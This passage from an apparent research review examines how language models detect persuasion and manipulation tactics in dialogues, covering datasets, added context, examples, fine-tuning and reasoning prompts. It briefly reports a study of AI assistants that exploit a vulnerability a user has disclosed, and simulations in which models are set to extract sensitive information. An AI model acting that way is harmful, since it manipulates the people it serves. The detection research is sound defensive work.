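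The score for each version could be r − f, the share of tactics that a reader flags minus the share of innocent twins they flag. A reader who can't tell the two apart scores about zero, whether they flag everything or nothing. The pattern of scores would then point to a cause:

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| People score low even when the fact is stated | The definition is unclear |
| Models score well below people even when the fact is stated | The model doesn't connect the fact with the definition |
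| Models match people when the fact is stated but fall behind when it is implied | The model lacks background knowledge or fails to draw the inference |
| Models match people on both the stated and implied versions | SITT's labels or prompt, or the weakness of older models, caused the low scores |
| People and models both improve with the balanced prompt | The original prompt was poor |

More than one of these results could appear at once, and the results could differ between techniques. To find out whether older models explain the low score, the researcher would test current models alongside Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another model from the original test, if one is still available.

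When the fact is withheld, the two texts are identical, so nobody can score reliably above zero. This version is still useful because it shows how readers guess. If people called 60% of these questions tactics and models called 10% tactics, the two groups would often disagree on real transcripts that lack the deciding fact, even if they read equally well. Annotators who readily guess "tactic" would then make a cautious model appear to have low recall.

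The more real transcripts resemble the withheld version, the more missing information matters in practice. Careful readers could estimate how many do by sorting a random sample into the three types. If most consistency cases in a collection lacked the deciding fact, a low score on those cases would be weak evidence about the model's ability.

To help explain errors on the implied version, the researcher could ask a further question after each label, such as "Was the salesperson free on other days?" If the model answers "no", it has failed to draw the inference. If it answers "yes" but didn't label the dialogue, it has drawn the inference but hasn't applied the definition. For scenes that rely on general knowledge, such as how automatic insurance renewals usually work, a separate question could check whether the model has that knowledge. These questions should come after the label because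 asking them first would give the model a hint.

The test would need more examples of these techniques than SITT had. With about 22 scenes for each of the nine techniques, every version would have roughly 200 tactics and 200 innocent twins. The margin of error for r − f would then be at most about 10 percentage points, or somewhat more if scenes for the same technique are similar. That is enough to detect a large drop between the stated and implied versions across all nine techniques combined, but a reliable result for low ball or foot-in-the-door alone would need many more than 22 scenes.

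## Giving the model more context

Adding context gives a model new facts, while asking it to reason about a speaker's intent only helps it use the facts it already has. The added context helps only if it includes the fact needed to choose the right label, such as the passer-by's earlier "yes". The passer-by's age or twenty earlier messages about the weather would not help.

Context should help a lot with the nine context modification and consistency techniques that depend on an earlier turn or an outside fact, but very little with the other six. Most published tests report one average over both kinds of case, so they can understate how much context helps in the cases where a detector needs it.

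### Earlier turns

The usual way to supply earlier turns is to put the whole conversation in the prompt and specify which part to label. *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation* (2025) uses a prompt with numbered turns and instructions to consider how each turn fits into the overall dialogue, then list the numbers of the manipulative ones. The models in the SITT test already received complete dialogues, so earlier turns could help them only where a dialogue began too late to include the relevant context.

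For *Persuasion for Good* (2019), Wang, Shi and colleagues collected 1,017 online conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate part of their pay for the task to a children's charity. They labelled the persuader's sentences in 300 of these conversations with ten strategies, including foot-in-the-door. Their classifier, a small neural network, labelled one sentence at a time. Its macro F1 was 59.0 out of 100 when it was given only that sentence. Adding the listener's previous utterance produced scores from 54.5 to 59.3, depending on how the network encoded the extra text.

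*Persuasive Dialogue Understanding* (Chen, Ghosal and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison on the same conversations with a stronger language model, RoBERTa. Macro F1 for the persuader's strategies was 63.3 when the classifier processed single utterances, 64.1 when it also processed the rest of the conversation, and 65.5 when it kept a separate record of what each speaker had said. The versions with context also had extra layers, which may explain some of the gain.

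These gains are small, but they are a poor measure of how much context helps with techniques that need the history. Foot-in-the-door accounts for only 134 of the 2,576 strategy labels. Macro F1 here averages eleven classes (the ten strategies and "no strategy"), so an 11-point improvement on foot-in-the-door alone would raise it by one point.

Many of the foot-in-the-door labels may not depend on the history either. Wang and colleagues define the strategy in the usual way, but one of their examples is a remark that even a small amount of help is a lot. A reader can recognise that from the sentence alone, and it would probably fall under "even a penny helps" in the SITT taxonomy.

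Chen and colleagues also found that their models did poorly when a listener refused early in the conversation and agreed much later. Current models can read the whole conversation at once, so the old results probably understate how much the conversation history would help them. The study would be easy to repeat, since the conversations are public and researchers still use them. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), for example, uses language models to label these conversations with 41 strategies.

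A repeat should also record which earlier turns each label depends on. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real conversations, does this for a different task, writing replies. It tests models with just the latest message, and then with that message plus only the earlier ones that annotators recorded as relevant. An influence test could add a third condition with the full history. If a model did well with the relevant turns but worse with the full history, that would suggest it had trouble finding the deciding fact rather than understanding it.

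### Relationship and roles

One sentence before the transcript can describe the speakers' relationship, such as "The first speaker is the second speaker's manager". But none of the fifteen deciding facts is a relationship, so this context mostly changes which interpretation is likely. "You said you cared about this" is more suspicious from a fundraiser than from a friend, but a fundraiser can also say it to thank a regular donor.

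There is little direct evidence. Chen and colleagues got a gain from separating the two speakers, which suggests that knowing who said what helps, but their model received no information about how the speakers knew each other. *Context Matters* (2025) deals with abusive replies on social media and uses features of both the reply and the message it answers. These features give a detector some information about the target of the abuse, but not much about the target's relationship with the abuser.

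In *Investigating Propaganda Considering the Discursive Context of Utterances*, Pritzkau (2023) trained RoBERTa on tweets by diplomats from China, Russia, the United States and the European Union. He wrote context into the input by adding short sentences after each tweet that gave its emotion, sentiment, number of interactions and country of origin. But the emotion and sentiment came from other models that had read the same tweet, so they added no outside facts.

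The number of interactions was new information but had little to do with persuasion. The median was about 450 for tweets with propaganda and 125 for the rest, so a detector could improve its score by flagging popular tweets. Pritzkau reports a macro F1 of 0.80 for detecting propaganda but no score for the same model without the added sentences, so it's unclear how much the context contributed. A system that warned people as soon as a message arrived also wouldn't have the interaction count.

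### What the listener has said, and who the listener is

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), which examines AI assistants that exploit a vulnerability a user has disclosed, provides the clearest evidence that personal context can decide a label. The researchers paired each reply that pushed the user towards something with two user messages that differed only in one sentence of disclosure. In an invented example, a user might ask about a loan in both messages but mention in only one that they have just lost their job. The same enthusiastic reply could be exploitative after that message and ordinary salesmanship after the other.

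Two judges labelled the new pairs. Of the 4,810 resulting rows, 4,226 belonged to replies whose label changed with the message. The researchers then trained a small language model, DeBERTa, on different parts of each pair. In the table, AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| What the detector read | AUROC | Accuracy |
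|---|---|---|
| The user's message alone | 58.6% | 58.0% |
| The assistant's reply alone | 50.9% | 50.5% |
| Both | 95.6% | 91.7% |

The result in the second row is expected from the limit on text-only detection, because most of the replies appear with both labels. The third row shows that even a small model can use the deciding fact when given it. But this model had been trained on thousands of similar pairs, and the judges found only 14.3% of the swapped pairs natural, compared with 40.0% of the originals. So a detector might have learned to detect whether a reply fitted the message, which would be harder in real conversations.

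A personality profile is a different kind of personal context. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate 1,350 LinkedIn conversations in which a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency contacts someone. The researchers instructed the sender to extract sensitive information in 900 of the conversations and removed that goal in the other 450. They also gave the person contacted a personality trait, such as high agreeableness or low conscientiousness.

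The SE-OmniGuard detector is given the listener's personality as well as the conversation. Three small models separately analyze that personality, the sender's strategy and any attempt to obtain sensitive information, and a larger model combines their findings. Its accuracy was 0.813, compared with 0.578 for GPT-4o given only the conversation and 0.668 for GPT-4o also given one malicious and one harmless example.

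Accuracy hides an important change in the type of error. The published scores fit a test set with 100 attacks and 100 harmless conversations for each kind of sender, and on that assumption they imply these counts:

| Detector | Attacks found, out of 300 | False alarms, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conversation only, no examples | 47 | 0 |
| SE-OmniGuard | about 246 | about 58 |

About 42 of the 58 false alarms came from the 100 harmless conversations with funding agencies. SE-OmniGuard detected far more attacks, but it also wrongly flagged many more innocent senders.

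The profile may not have caused either change. SE-OmniGuard also had a list of attack strategies and divided the work among several models, so the comparison can't isolate the profile's effect. Personality may also not help much. In the simulations, attacks often succeeded against agreeable people. Knowing that someone is agreeable helps a system decide whom to warn, but it doesn't help much in identifying an attack, because agreeable people receive honest messages from recruiters too. For a consistency tactic, what the listener has agreed to matters more than their temperament.

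### Outside knowledge

Outside knowledge can be about influence techniques or about the situation. Knowledge of techniques is usually given as definitions in the prompt. In *Proactive Defense*, Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) compared a prompt that only named persuasion techniques with one that also described them, using synthetic texts covering 23 techniques.

The effect of adding descriptions depended on the model. With them, Llama 3 8B's score for whataboutism, which answers a criticism by pointing to someone else's faults, rose from 0.11 to 0.70. Gemma 2 27B's score for false dilemma, a close relative of limited choice, fell from 1.00 to 0.53. GPT-4 did slightly better without descriptions. Sawiński and colleagues also found that longer definitions didn't help every model they tested, so a result for one model and prompt doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

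A definition of a technique doesn't include the facts of a particular case, such as which days a salesperson has free. When a technique works by leaving something out, the detector needs a separate account of those facts. In *What People Choose Not to Say*, Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark for ways of manipulating information in conversation, such as withholding and evasion. They point out that understanding these requires reasoning about the underlying facts and about what each participant knows.

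Whether those facts are available depends on who is using the detector. A company auditing its own sales chatbot has the price list, the full set of options and the chatbot's instructions, so it can check for limited choice or a hidden default. A customer who pastes the same conversation into a detector usually has none of this information.

### Irony and toxicity

Researchers have studied context for longer in two related tasks, and the best-known results seem to conflict.

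In *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)* (2014), Wallace, Choe and colleagues asked three students to label irony in 3,020 Reddit comments. The students first saw only the comment but could ask for the discussion around it or the linked page. They did so for 30% of comments on average, with individual rates from 12% to 56%. They often changed their labels after seeing the context, and one student switched from "ironic" to "not ironic" 86 times.

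The researchers also trained a simple classifier that counted words and punctuation. Its odds of error were about 2.6 times as high on comments for which at least one student had requested context, after adjusting for whether the comment was ironic. Because the classifier was never given context, this result shows that people and the classifier had trouble with many of the same comments, but not that context would have fixed the classifier's errors.

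In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two separate groups label the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions. Only one group saw the previous comment and the discussion's title as context. The majority label differed between the groups for 13 comments, or 5.2%.

That figure makes context look less important than it was, because very few of the comments were labelled toxic. The group without context labelled 11 as toxic and the group with context labelled 16. Of the 20 comments that at least one group labelled toxic, 9 were labelled toxic only with context, 4 only without it, and 7 by both groups. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each group gave only three judgements per comment and no third group repeated either condition.

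The researchers then labelled another 20,000 comments, half of them with context, and tested several classifiers. Adding the previous comment did not reliably help. The AUROC of one classifier, BERT, fell from 75.9% to 74.6% or 73.3%, depending on the method. The AUROC of Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, rose from 79.3% to 81.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Only 151 of the comments labelled in context were toxic, and each test used about a fifth of them, roughly 30, so a real gain of two or three points would be hard to detect.

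A later study by some of the same researchers largely explains the conflict. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 news comments that annotators had labelled without context and asked new annotators to label them with the previous comment shown. The yes-or-no toxicity label stayed the same for 94.7% of the comments. The exceptions included comments like "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile until the reader learns that the previous comment asked for the title of a "hell out" film.

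The researchers ran Perspective on every comment with and without the previous comment. Context had no visible effect across the whole set. But on comments where context had changed the share of annotators who saw toxicity by at least 20 percentage points, Perspective made smaller errors with context than without it.

Simple arithmetic shows how both older findings can be true. Suppose context raises a detector's accuracy from 50% to 90% on cases that depend on it, but the extra text lowers accuracy by 2 points on all the others:

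| Share of cases that depend on context | Gain on those cases | Loss on the others | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 points | 1.9 points | +0.1 points |
| 30% | 12.0 points | 1.4 points | +10.6 points |

The 5% and 30% in the two studies don't measure the same thing, because a person can ask for context and then keep the original label. The subjects also differ, since an ironic comment often uses the same words as a sincere one, while many toxic comments contain an insult that is recognizable without context. Context-dependent influence is more like irony, so a test on a general collection of persuasive texts could easily show no benefit from context even if context were essential for detecting foot-in-the-door.

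Later results on hate speech are mixed, as this would predict. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists three earlier studies in which article titles, usernames or previous comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points. It also cites work in which generic context had little effect or made detection worse. One 2023 study appears in both groups. According to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), most systems still classify comments in isolation.

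### What context costs

A long record can distract a detector. The worst way of adding one previous utterance lowered the donation classifier's score by 4.5 points. People have similar trouble. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed annotators more of the earlier discussion, the annotators tended to ignore it completely. The researchers went back to showing a single previous comment and asked a question about it to make sure people read it. Anyone testing a detector can measure distraction by adding an equally long passage from an unrelated conversation. If the score falls, the passage's length or irrelevance is hurting the detector's performance.

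The record may also contain pressure that affects the detector. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) describes a test in which a user argues more and more insistently for a wrong answer to a factual question. The researchers compare the model's answer under this pressure with its answers in a clean conversation and after an instruction to ignore the pressure. A similar test could check whether a detector becomes less likely to flag a speaker who has repeated "I'm only trying to help" for twenty turns.

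A profile can make a detector too quick to flag manipulation. Suppose a note says that the speaker has manipulated this listener before, which raises the chance that "You said you cared about this" is a tactic from 30% to 60%. A detector that flagged every such line would still be wrong 40% of the time. If a note says that the listener is vulnerable, a detector may treat ordinary requests to that person as exploitation. A user's own description of a quarrel may also be one-sided. A test of added context should therefore include innocent dialogues with the same profiles and report false alarms separately from recall.

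Personal information may not be available. Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge that a real system often wouldn't know the listener's personality, and suggest inferring it from past interactions. Wang and colleagues asked participants 62 questions about personality, values and decision-making before the conversations began, more than most people would answer to get a warning about a sales call.

Even available information may be unlawful to use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to have a legal basis for processing personal data and gives extra protection to information about health, religion or political opinions. Inferring someone's personality from their messages also counts as processing. In a conversation, the listener's consent doesn't cover the speaker. Wang and colleagues argue that persuasive systems should explain why they collect psychological information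 and obtain active consent, and the same reasoning applies to detectors.

A detector often needs much less than a profile of the listener. For foot-in-the-door, the only context it needs is whether the listener recently granted a smaller request. The listener could provide that directly, and only when it might matter. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict which comments people would judge differently in context, and it reached an AUROC of 80.5% from the comment alone. A similar model for influence could pick out ambiguous lines, so the detector would not have to read the rest of the person's history.

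### A comparison using IMPACTeen

IMPACTeen, the Polish dataset about influence on teenagers, offers a practical way to test the effect of relationships and settings. Szczęsny and colleagues released the specification from which DeepSeek-V3 wrote each text, including the relationship, setting and goal. A researcher could give the same model the same texts under six conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives | Purpose |
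|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text | Baseline |
| 2 | Text and relationship | Effect of the relationship |
| 3 | Text, relationship and setting | Added effect of the setting |
| 4 | Text, relationship, setting and goal | Likely upper limit |
| 5 | Text, with the relationship and setting of another text | Effect of irrelevant context |
| 6 | Relationship and setting, without the text | How far these facts give away the label |

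The goal should have its own condition because it describes the attempt at influence. Giving the model a goal such as "encouraging specific actions" reveals that someone is trying to influence someone else, which a real detector would have to infer.

Three other fields would leak even more and should stay out of the prompt. One names the technique that DeepSeek-V3 had to use, another records whether the technique should be subtle or obvious, and the third gives the target's expected resistance. The 100 texts narrated by a teenager need separate scores, because the narrator can reveal the answer.

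The researchers made 40 new texts without influence by rewriting existing texts to remove it. If these texts have no recorded goal, the model can tell from the empty field that influence is absent, but if they keep the original goal, the model receives false information. The safest solution is to leave out the goal for every text when asking the model whether influence is present, and to write a correct relationship and setting for each one.

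Texts related to the test examples can also leak into training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote three texts from each specification, so all three share the same relationship, setting, goal and intended technique. If one is among the training or in-context examples and another is in the test set, the model may recognise the combination. All texts from one specification, including any rewritten versions, should therefore stay on the same side of the split. The dataset comes divided into ten parts, but a researcher should check that the division follows this rule before using it.

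The recorded context may not match the final text, because DeepSeek-V3 was prompted to treat the situation as loose inspiration and annotators later edited more than half of the texts. Someone should check each recorded relationship and setting against the text and correct any that don't fit.

The labels are a larger problem, because the annotators worked only from the texts. If knowing about a relationship would have changed their judgement, the existing labels don't reflect that, and a model that used the relationship correctly would lose points. There was a similar mismatch in the toxicity study, because Perspective was trained on labels that people gave without seeing context. A researcher should therefore collect two new sets of labels for at least a sample of the texts, one from people who see the relationship and setting and one from people who don't, and score the model against both.

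One text from each of the 330 specifications would be enough for a first result. Suppose an answer counts as correct when it matches the technique most annotators chose, and that adding context corrects 8% of the model's answers but makes another 3% wrong. Accuracy would rise by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Results for a single technique would be much less certain.

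This comparison could show whether knowing the speakers' relationship helps the model detect techniques such as guilt, gratitude and authority, but the dataset has no context modification or consistency techniques. To test those, researchers could write matched dialogues from the same kind of specification, adding a field for the deciding fact, such as "the listener agreed to a smaller request last week". They could then show the model that field in only half of the runs.

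## Adding labelled examples and training data

Labelled examples show a model how people labelled other dialogues, which can teach it what counts as a given technique, but they add no facts about the dialogue it is judging. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues write that better detection "most probably requires larger datasets", and they also recommend fine-tuning, which means training a model further on labelled examples. They did not train any models, so their test provides no direct evidence for either proposal.

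A larger dataset can improve a detector if it is used for training, but not if it is used only for testing. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's true recall for consistency is 8%, testing it on ten times as many dialogues would only make the estimate more precise.

### Thirty examples in a prompt

The most relevant training experiment used IMPACTeen, the Polish texts about influence on teenagers. Markiewicz and colleagues set aside the 150 texts that their annotators had labelled twice for training two models, and the other 871 for testing. They used majority labels and dropped texts without a clear majority, which left 139 for training and 800 for testing.

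One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, received the examples in its prompt. The table gives its Jaccard similarity with the majority labels, averaged over ten runs for each number of examples.

| Examples in the prompt | With first-round labels | With second-round labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| 3 | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| 10 | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| 30 | 0.521 | 0.536 |

The first three examples added 0.07, and each tripling after that added 0.03 to 0.04. The gains had not levelled off at 30 examples, the most the researchers tried.

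They fine-tuned a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on all 139 texts. Its score more than doubled, from 0.124 to 0.268 with the first-round labels and 0.275 with the second-round labels, but it was still well below DeepSeek-V3.2's score with no examples. Anyone who can use a stronger model should probably try that before fine-tuning a weak one.

Some of DeepSeek's gain may have come from learning how many labels to give. Texts with influence have 1.81 technique labels on average. Suppose a text has two correct labels and the model lists five techniques, including both. Its Jaccard similarity is 2 / 5, or 0.40. If the examples teach it to list only three, still including both, the score rises to 2 / 3, or 0.67, even though the model has found no technique it missed before. The researchers report neither precision nor recall, so we can't tell how much this mattered. A prompt that gave the usual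 number of labels but no examples would be a useful comparison.

Overlap between the examples and the test could also have contributed to the gain, since the researchers don't report keeping texts from the same specification on the same side of the split. But with three texts per specification, the 30 examples would share a specification with only about 60 of the 800 test texts. Even perfect answers on all 60 would raise the average by less than 0.05, and it rose by 0.15.

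### Better labels or more of them

With 30 examples, second-round labels gave a score 0.015 higher than first-round labels. That is about 40% of the gain from using 30 examples instead of 10 with first-round labels. Relabelling existing texts may therefore be worth considering before collecting new ones.

The difference is large compared with the variation between runs, but it doesn't prove that the second-round labels were more correct. The same people labelled the 871 test texts between the two rounds, and they may have carried habits from that work into the second round. For the fine-tuned model, the difference was only 0.007, and the researchers report no repeated runs.

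The models scored much lower under the looser two-vote rule, perhaps partly because it kept 69 more texts in the test set, on which the annotators had agreed less. Even if DeepSeek had scored zero on all 69, its best average would have fallen from 0.536 to 0.493. Any larger drop would have to come from changed labels, either on the other texts or in the examples. The researchers don't report how large the drop was.

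Given this result, adding thousands of new dialogues to SITT could help less than their number suggests if a single vote is still enough to assign a label.

### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment can't show whether examples help with the two weak categories, context modification and consistency, because none of IMPACTeen's 20 techniques belongs to either. Seven of the techniques appeal to emotions, four to social norms, three to liking, three to reciprocity, two to self-image and one to authority. An average over them reveals little about low ball or default settings.

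Door-in-the-face is the closest substitute in the dataset, because a reader has to connect two turns to recognise it. If 30 examples improved detection of door-in-the-face as much as detection of flattery, examples could probably help a model connect turns. Markiewicz and colleagues report only the average across all techniques, but the texts and labels are public, so repeating the experiment with a separate score for each technique would take little work.

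Training on IMPACTeen might even make a detector worse at finding consistency tactics. The prompt allowed DeepSeek-V3 to add techniques other than the one requested, so some texts may contain consistency tactics that the annotators had no label for. A model trained on this data to choose among all 58 SITT techniques would learn from each missing label that the tactic was absent.

Many of SITT's consistency and context modification dialogues also lack a technique label from those categories. Researchers who train on either dataset should treat the missing labels as unknown and exclude them from the training loss.

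Filling in the missing SITT labels would also be the easiest way to get more labelled examples. If the category labels are right, each dialogue with a category label contains at least one technique from that category. A second round of annotation would then raise the number of technique labels from 45 to at least 257 for context modification, and from 114 to at least 232 for consistency, without new dialogues.

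### Rare techniques

Many SITT techniques have fewer than ten labelled cases, so one answer can change a technique's recall substantially. The table uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results in Polish.

| Technique or category | Labelled cases | Found | Recall | Effect of one case on recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting face to face | 2 | 0 | 0% | 50 points | 0% to 84% |
| Unavailability | 3 | 3 | 100% | 33 points | 29% to 100% |
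| Low ball | 5 | 0 | 0% | 20 points | 0% to 52% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points | 5% to 85% |
| Door-in-the-face | 7 | 1 | 14% | 14 points | 0% to 58% |
| That's-not-all | 49 | 0 | 0% | 2 points | 0% to 7% |
| Consistency (category) | 232 | 18 | 8% | 0.4 points | 5% to 12% |

Claude appears to be much better at foot-in-the-door than at low ball, but the intervals overlap so much that the reverse could be true. In their study of emotional techniques, Markiewicz and colleagues left out four of the fifteen techniques because each had fewer than 25 annotations. Even 25 cases can leave a margin of error of 20 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 takes about 100 cases.

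Annotators marked low ball in 5 of 746 dialogues, so collecting 100 cases would take about 15,000 dialogues of the same kind. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues paid their 11 annotators 1,500 zloty each. At the same cost per dialogue, labelling 15,000 would cost about 330,000 zloty. Most of the new labels would be for fear, guilt and other emotional techniques, which already have plenty of examples.

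The researchers trace the imbalance to the two existing datasets from which they took most of their dialogues, and say they couldn't have recognised it before annotation was complete. They plan to add the underrepresented techniques to a later edition. Counting the labels weekly would reveal such gaps early enough to look for the missing techniques.

Rare techniques are also easy to miss when researchers choose prompt examples at random. A random sample of 30 SITT dialogues would have about an 18% chance of including even one case of low ball. Researchers should instead choose examples by technique, with at least one positive case and one near miss for each.

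An overall score may not show whether the added examples or training data helped. The two weak categories account for only 159 of SITT's 2,177 technique labels. If a model went from finding none of these to finding all of them, its overall recall would rise by only 7 percentage points, and it could gain as much by finding more cases of fear and guilt. A test of extra training data should therefore report results separately for the rare techniques, or at least for the two categories.

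### Synthetic persuasion

Language models can write examples of rare techniques, but some techniques are easier for them to generate than others. Szczęsny and colleagues aimed for a reasonably balanced set but got an uneven one. The examples also need checking. The SITT researchers kept 159 of the 174 examples they requested from GPT-4o.

In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) introduced Persuaficial, a much larger benchmark for persuasion in general, with about 65,000 synthetic texts in six languages. They started with human-written persuasive passages from news articles, diplomats' tweets and Reddit discussions. Four language models then produced four versions of each passage: a paraphrase, a subtler version, a more intense one, and a new text based on a one-sentence summary.

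Each passage therefore has 16 synthetic versions, so the 65,000 texts come from about 4,000 originals. Training a detector on them would give it far less variety than training it on 65,000 separate passages. If versions of the same passage were in both the training and test sets, the detector could also score well by recognising the passage.

Modzelewski and colleagues didn't train detectors on these texts. They asked four language models, without giving them examples, whether each text was persuasive. Compared with the human originals, average F1 changed as follows:

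| Synthetic version | Change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.67% lower |
| More intense | 5.33% higher |
| New text from a summary | 9.75% higher |
| Subtler | 20.42% lower |

When language models write persuasion without constraints, they seem to make it more obvious than people do. If a researcher simply asked a model for thousands of examples of consistency tactics, those might be exaggerated too. A detector trained on them could do well on other synthetic texts but miss a fundraiser's subtler use of the same tactics.

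Asking for subtlety produces harder examples, but they may no longer contain the technique. In a check of 400 English texts from the benchmark, both annotators found that 97.69% were persuasive and followed the instructions. That figure combines all four versions, so the failure rate could be higher among the subtle ones.

Persuaficial can't help much with rare techniques, because it labels texts only as persuasive or not. Modzelewski and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which BERT, a small language model, generalised poorly to new data even after fine-tuning on several datasets, while large models did well without fine-tuning. Any detector trained on synthetic influence should be tested on conversations between people, taken from a source not used in training.

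#### New labels for old dialogues

Synthetic data can also consist of new labels for existing dialogues. *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation* describes a way to add such labels to MentalManip, the dataset of mostly film dialogue that supplied most of SITT's texts. A reasoning model read each dialogue ten times, listing the manipulative lines each time, and another model combined the ten lists. The researchers then fine-tuned small Llama models, first to find those lines and then to classify whole dialogues.

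Their best model identified manipulation with an accuracy of 0.826, compared with 0.768 for an earlier fine-tuned model. For the 11 manipulation techniques, accuracy rose from 0.029 to 0.357, but F1 rose only from 0.490 to 0.529. The earlier model found 82% of the technique labels but also gave many wrong ones. The new model was more precise but found only 53%, so anyone worried about missed techniques might not consider it an improvement.

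The earlier model was also an older Llama. The researchers don't report how the newer models perform after ordinary fine-tuning on the same dialogues, so the extra labels may not have caused the gain.

The labels may also be unreliable. The prompt stated that certain lines contained manipulation, which would encourage the reasoning model to find some. Combining ten answers reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time. The researchers checked a sample by hand but give no error rate. They demonstrate the trained model on a conversation in which one person distrusts a man whom the other feels obliged to see. The model labels "Don't go" and the advice to file a report as manipulative, but without more context, both could equally express a friend's concern.

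#### Techniques in combination

Volkova and colleagues argue that persuasion techniques work differently in combination than alone, and advise training detectors on texts that contain several. They didn't test this advice, and their evidence for the argument is indirect. They estimated the effects of each technique with two statistical methods, one of which also follows indirect links between measures such as emotion and attitude. The estimated effect of whataboutism on attitude, for example, was 0.18 with one method and 0.35 with the other. These figures compare two methods rather than texts with one technique and texts with several.

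The training set needs examples of consistency tactics with and without emotional pressure, as well as emotional pressure without consistency tactics. SITT dialogues contain 2.9 labelled techniques on average, and most include an appeal to emotions. A detector trained only on isolated consistency tactics would have no examples of one alongside a threat or a guilt trip. But if every training example combined the two, the detector could learn to treat emotional pressure as a sign of a consistency tactic.

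### Writing the history into the dialogue

A generated dialogue can give a consistency tactic a real history by including the event that the tactic exploits. For foot-in-the-door, the listener has to grant a small request before the speaker makes a larger one in a later turn. A line such as "You said you'd help" is not enough, because the speaker could be wrong or lying, and a detector trained on such lines might learn only to look for "you said".

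The existing prompts make this kind of dialogue less likely. SITT asked GPT-4o for examples that were preferably single utterances, which can't show a listener accepting one offer and then hearing a worse one. IMPACTeen requested mid-conversation fragments, which does little harm to an example of flattery but could easily cut off the first half of a foot-in-the-door sequence.

A better specification would state what the listener did earlier, which turn shows it, and how the speaker uses it later. The generator could then write a matching innocent dialogue with as few changes as possible:

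| Technique | With the tactic | Innocent match |
|---|---|---|
| Low ball | The listener agrees to help with some slides, then learns that there are sixty | The listener learns that there are sixty slides, then agrees to help |
| Foot-in-the-door | The listener agrees to water the plants, then the neighbour asks for help with the dog | The listener says no to the plants, then the neighbour asks for help with the dog |

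The low-ball pair can use almost the same sentences in a different order, so a detector can't use vocabulary alone to tell the two versions apart. The foot-in-the-door pair is easier to tell apart because only one version contains a "yes" to the neighbour. The set should also include dialogues in which the listener agrees to something unrelated, or agrees only after the larger request, to remove this clue.

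Someone who doesn't know the intended label should then read each dialogue and point to the turn where the listener made the commitment. If the reader can't find it, the dialogue shouldn't count as an example of the tactic. A hundred pairs for each of the five techniques that depend on an earlier turn would come to 1,000 dialogues. Reading them would take about 100 hours at six minutes each, the time IMPACTeen's annotators needed per text.

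The researcher can also check whether the detector uses the history by deleting the opening turns from some unused test dialogues. If the detector still flags "Could you take the dog too?" just as often, it is reacting to the wording of the request rather than the history.

### Facts that no example contains

More data is most likely to help when a model has the facts it needs but the intended label is unclear. For example, SITT's prompt puts a chain of easy "yes" questions in one category, and its taxonomy puts it in another. A few well-chosen dialogues, all labelled the same way, could teach a model which convention to follow, but the annotators have to agree on that convention first.

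Training examples can't supply a fact that is missing from the dialogue the model is judging. Generated training dialogues could include a note that the salesperson offering Tuesday or Thursday is free all week, and a model could learn to use such notes. But the model would still have to guess when a real customer pasted in the conversation without a note.

Training can make those guesses worse. Suppose a researcher balances a synthetic dataset so that half of its unexplained "Tuesday or Thursday" questions are examples of limited choice. A detector trained on it could learn to flag all such questions and be right half the time. If only 5% of these questions in real calls are tactics, the same detector would raise 95 false alarms for every 5 correct warnings.

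A learning curve could show which techniques need more data. A researcher would train the same model with 0, 10, 30 and 100 matched pairs per technique and score each version with r − f, as in the test with matched dialogues. They would score techniques separately according to whether the deciding fact is in the sentence, earlier in the dialogue or outside the text. If shortage of data is the problem, scores should rise with the number of pairs when the fact is in the sentence or an earlier turn. When the fact is outside the text, scores should stay near zero regardless of the number of pairs. If they rise there too, the generated dialogues probably contain a clue, such as pushier wording in those with the tactic.

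## Adding reasoning, by prompt or by training

To recognise the low-ball technique, a reader has to track what each person knew and when. In the example of the colleague with sixty slides, a model that reasons in writing before it answers could note that the listener agreed before learning how many slides there were, and use this note to choose a label.

Psychologists call the ability to infer other people's beliefs, wishes and intentions theory of mind. Such reasoning can't recover a fact that the dialogue leaves out, so it should help most when the clues are scattered over several turns. Most published tests, however, only have models judge whether a dialogue is manipulative, so they provide indirect evidence about consistency and context modification.

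### Prompts that ask about intentions

In *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, Ma, Na and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 read a whole conversation and summarise what each of the two speakers wanted. They then gave GPT-4 the dialogue and both summaries and asked whether the dialogue contained manipulation. The test dialogues came from the film dataset MentalManip, and the published scores imply that 605 were manipulative and 271 were not.

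| Prompt | Manipulative dialogues missed | Innocent dialogues flagged | Accuracy | r − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 187 | 96 | 67.7% | 0.34 |
| Three examples | 180 | 94 | 68.7% | 0.36 |
| Chain of thought | 159 | 101 | 70.3% | 0.36 |
| Intent-aware | 130 | 110 | 72.6% | 0.38 |

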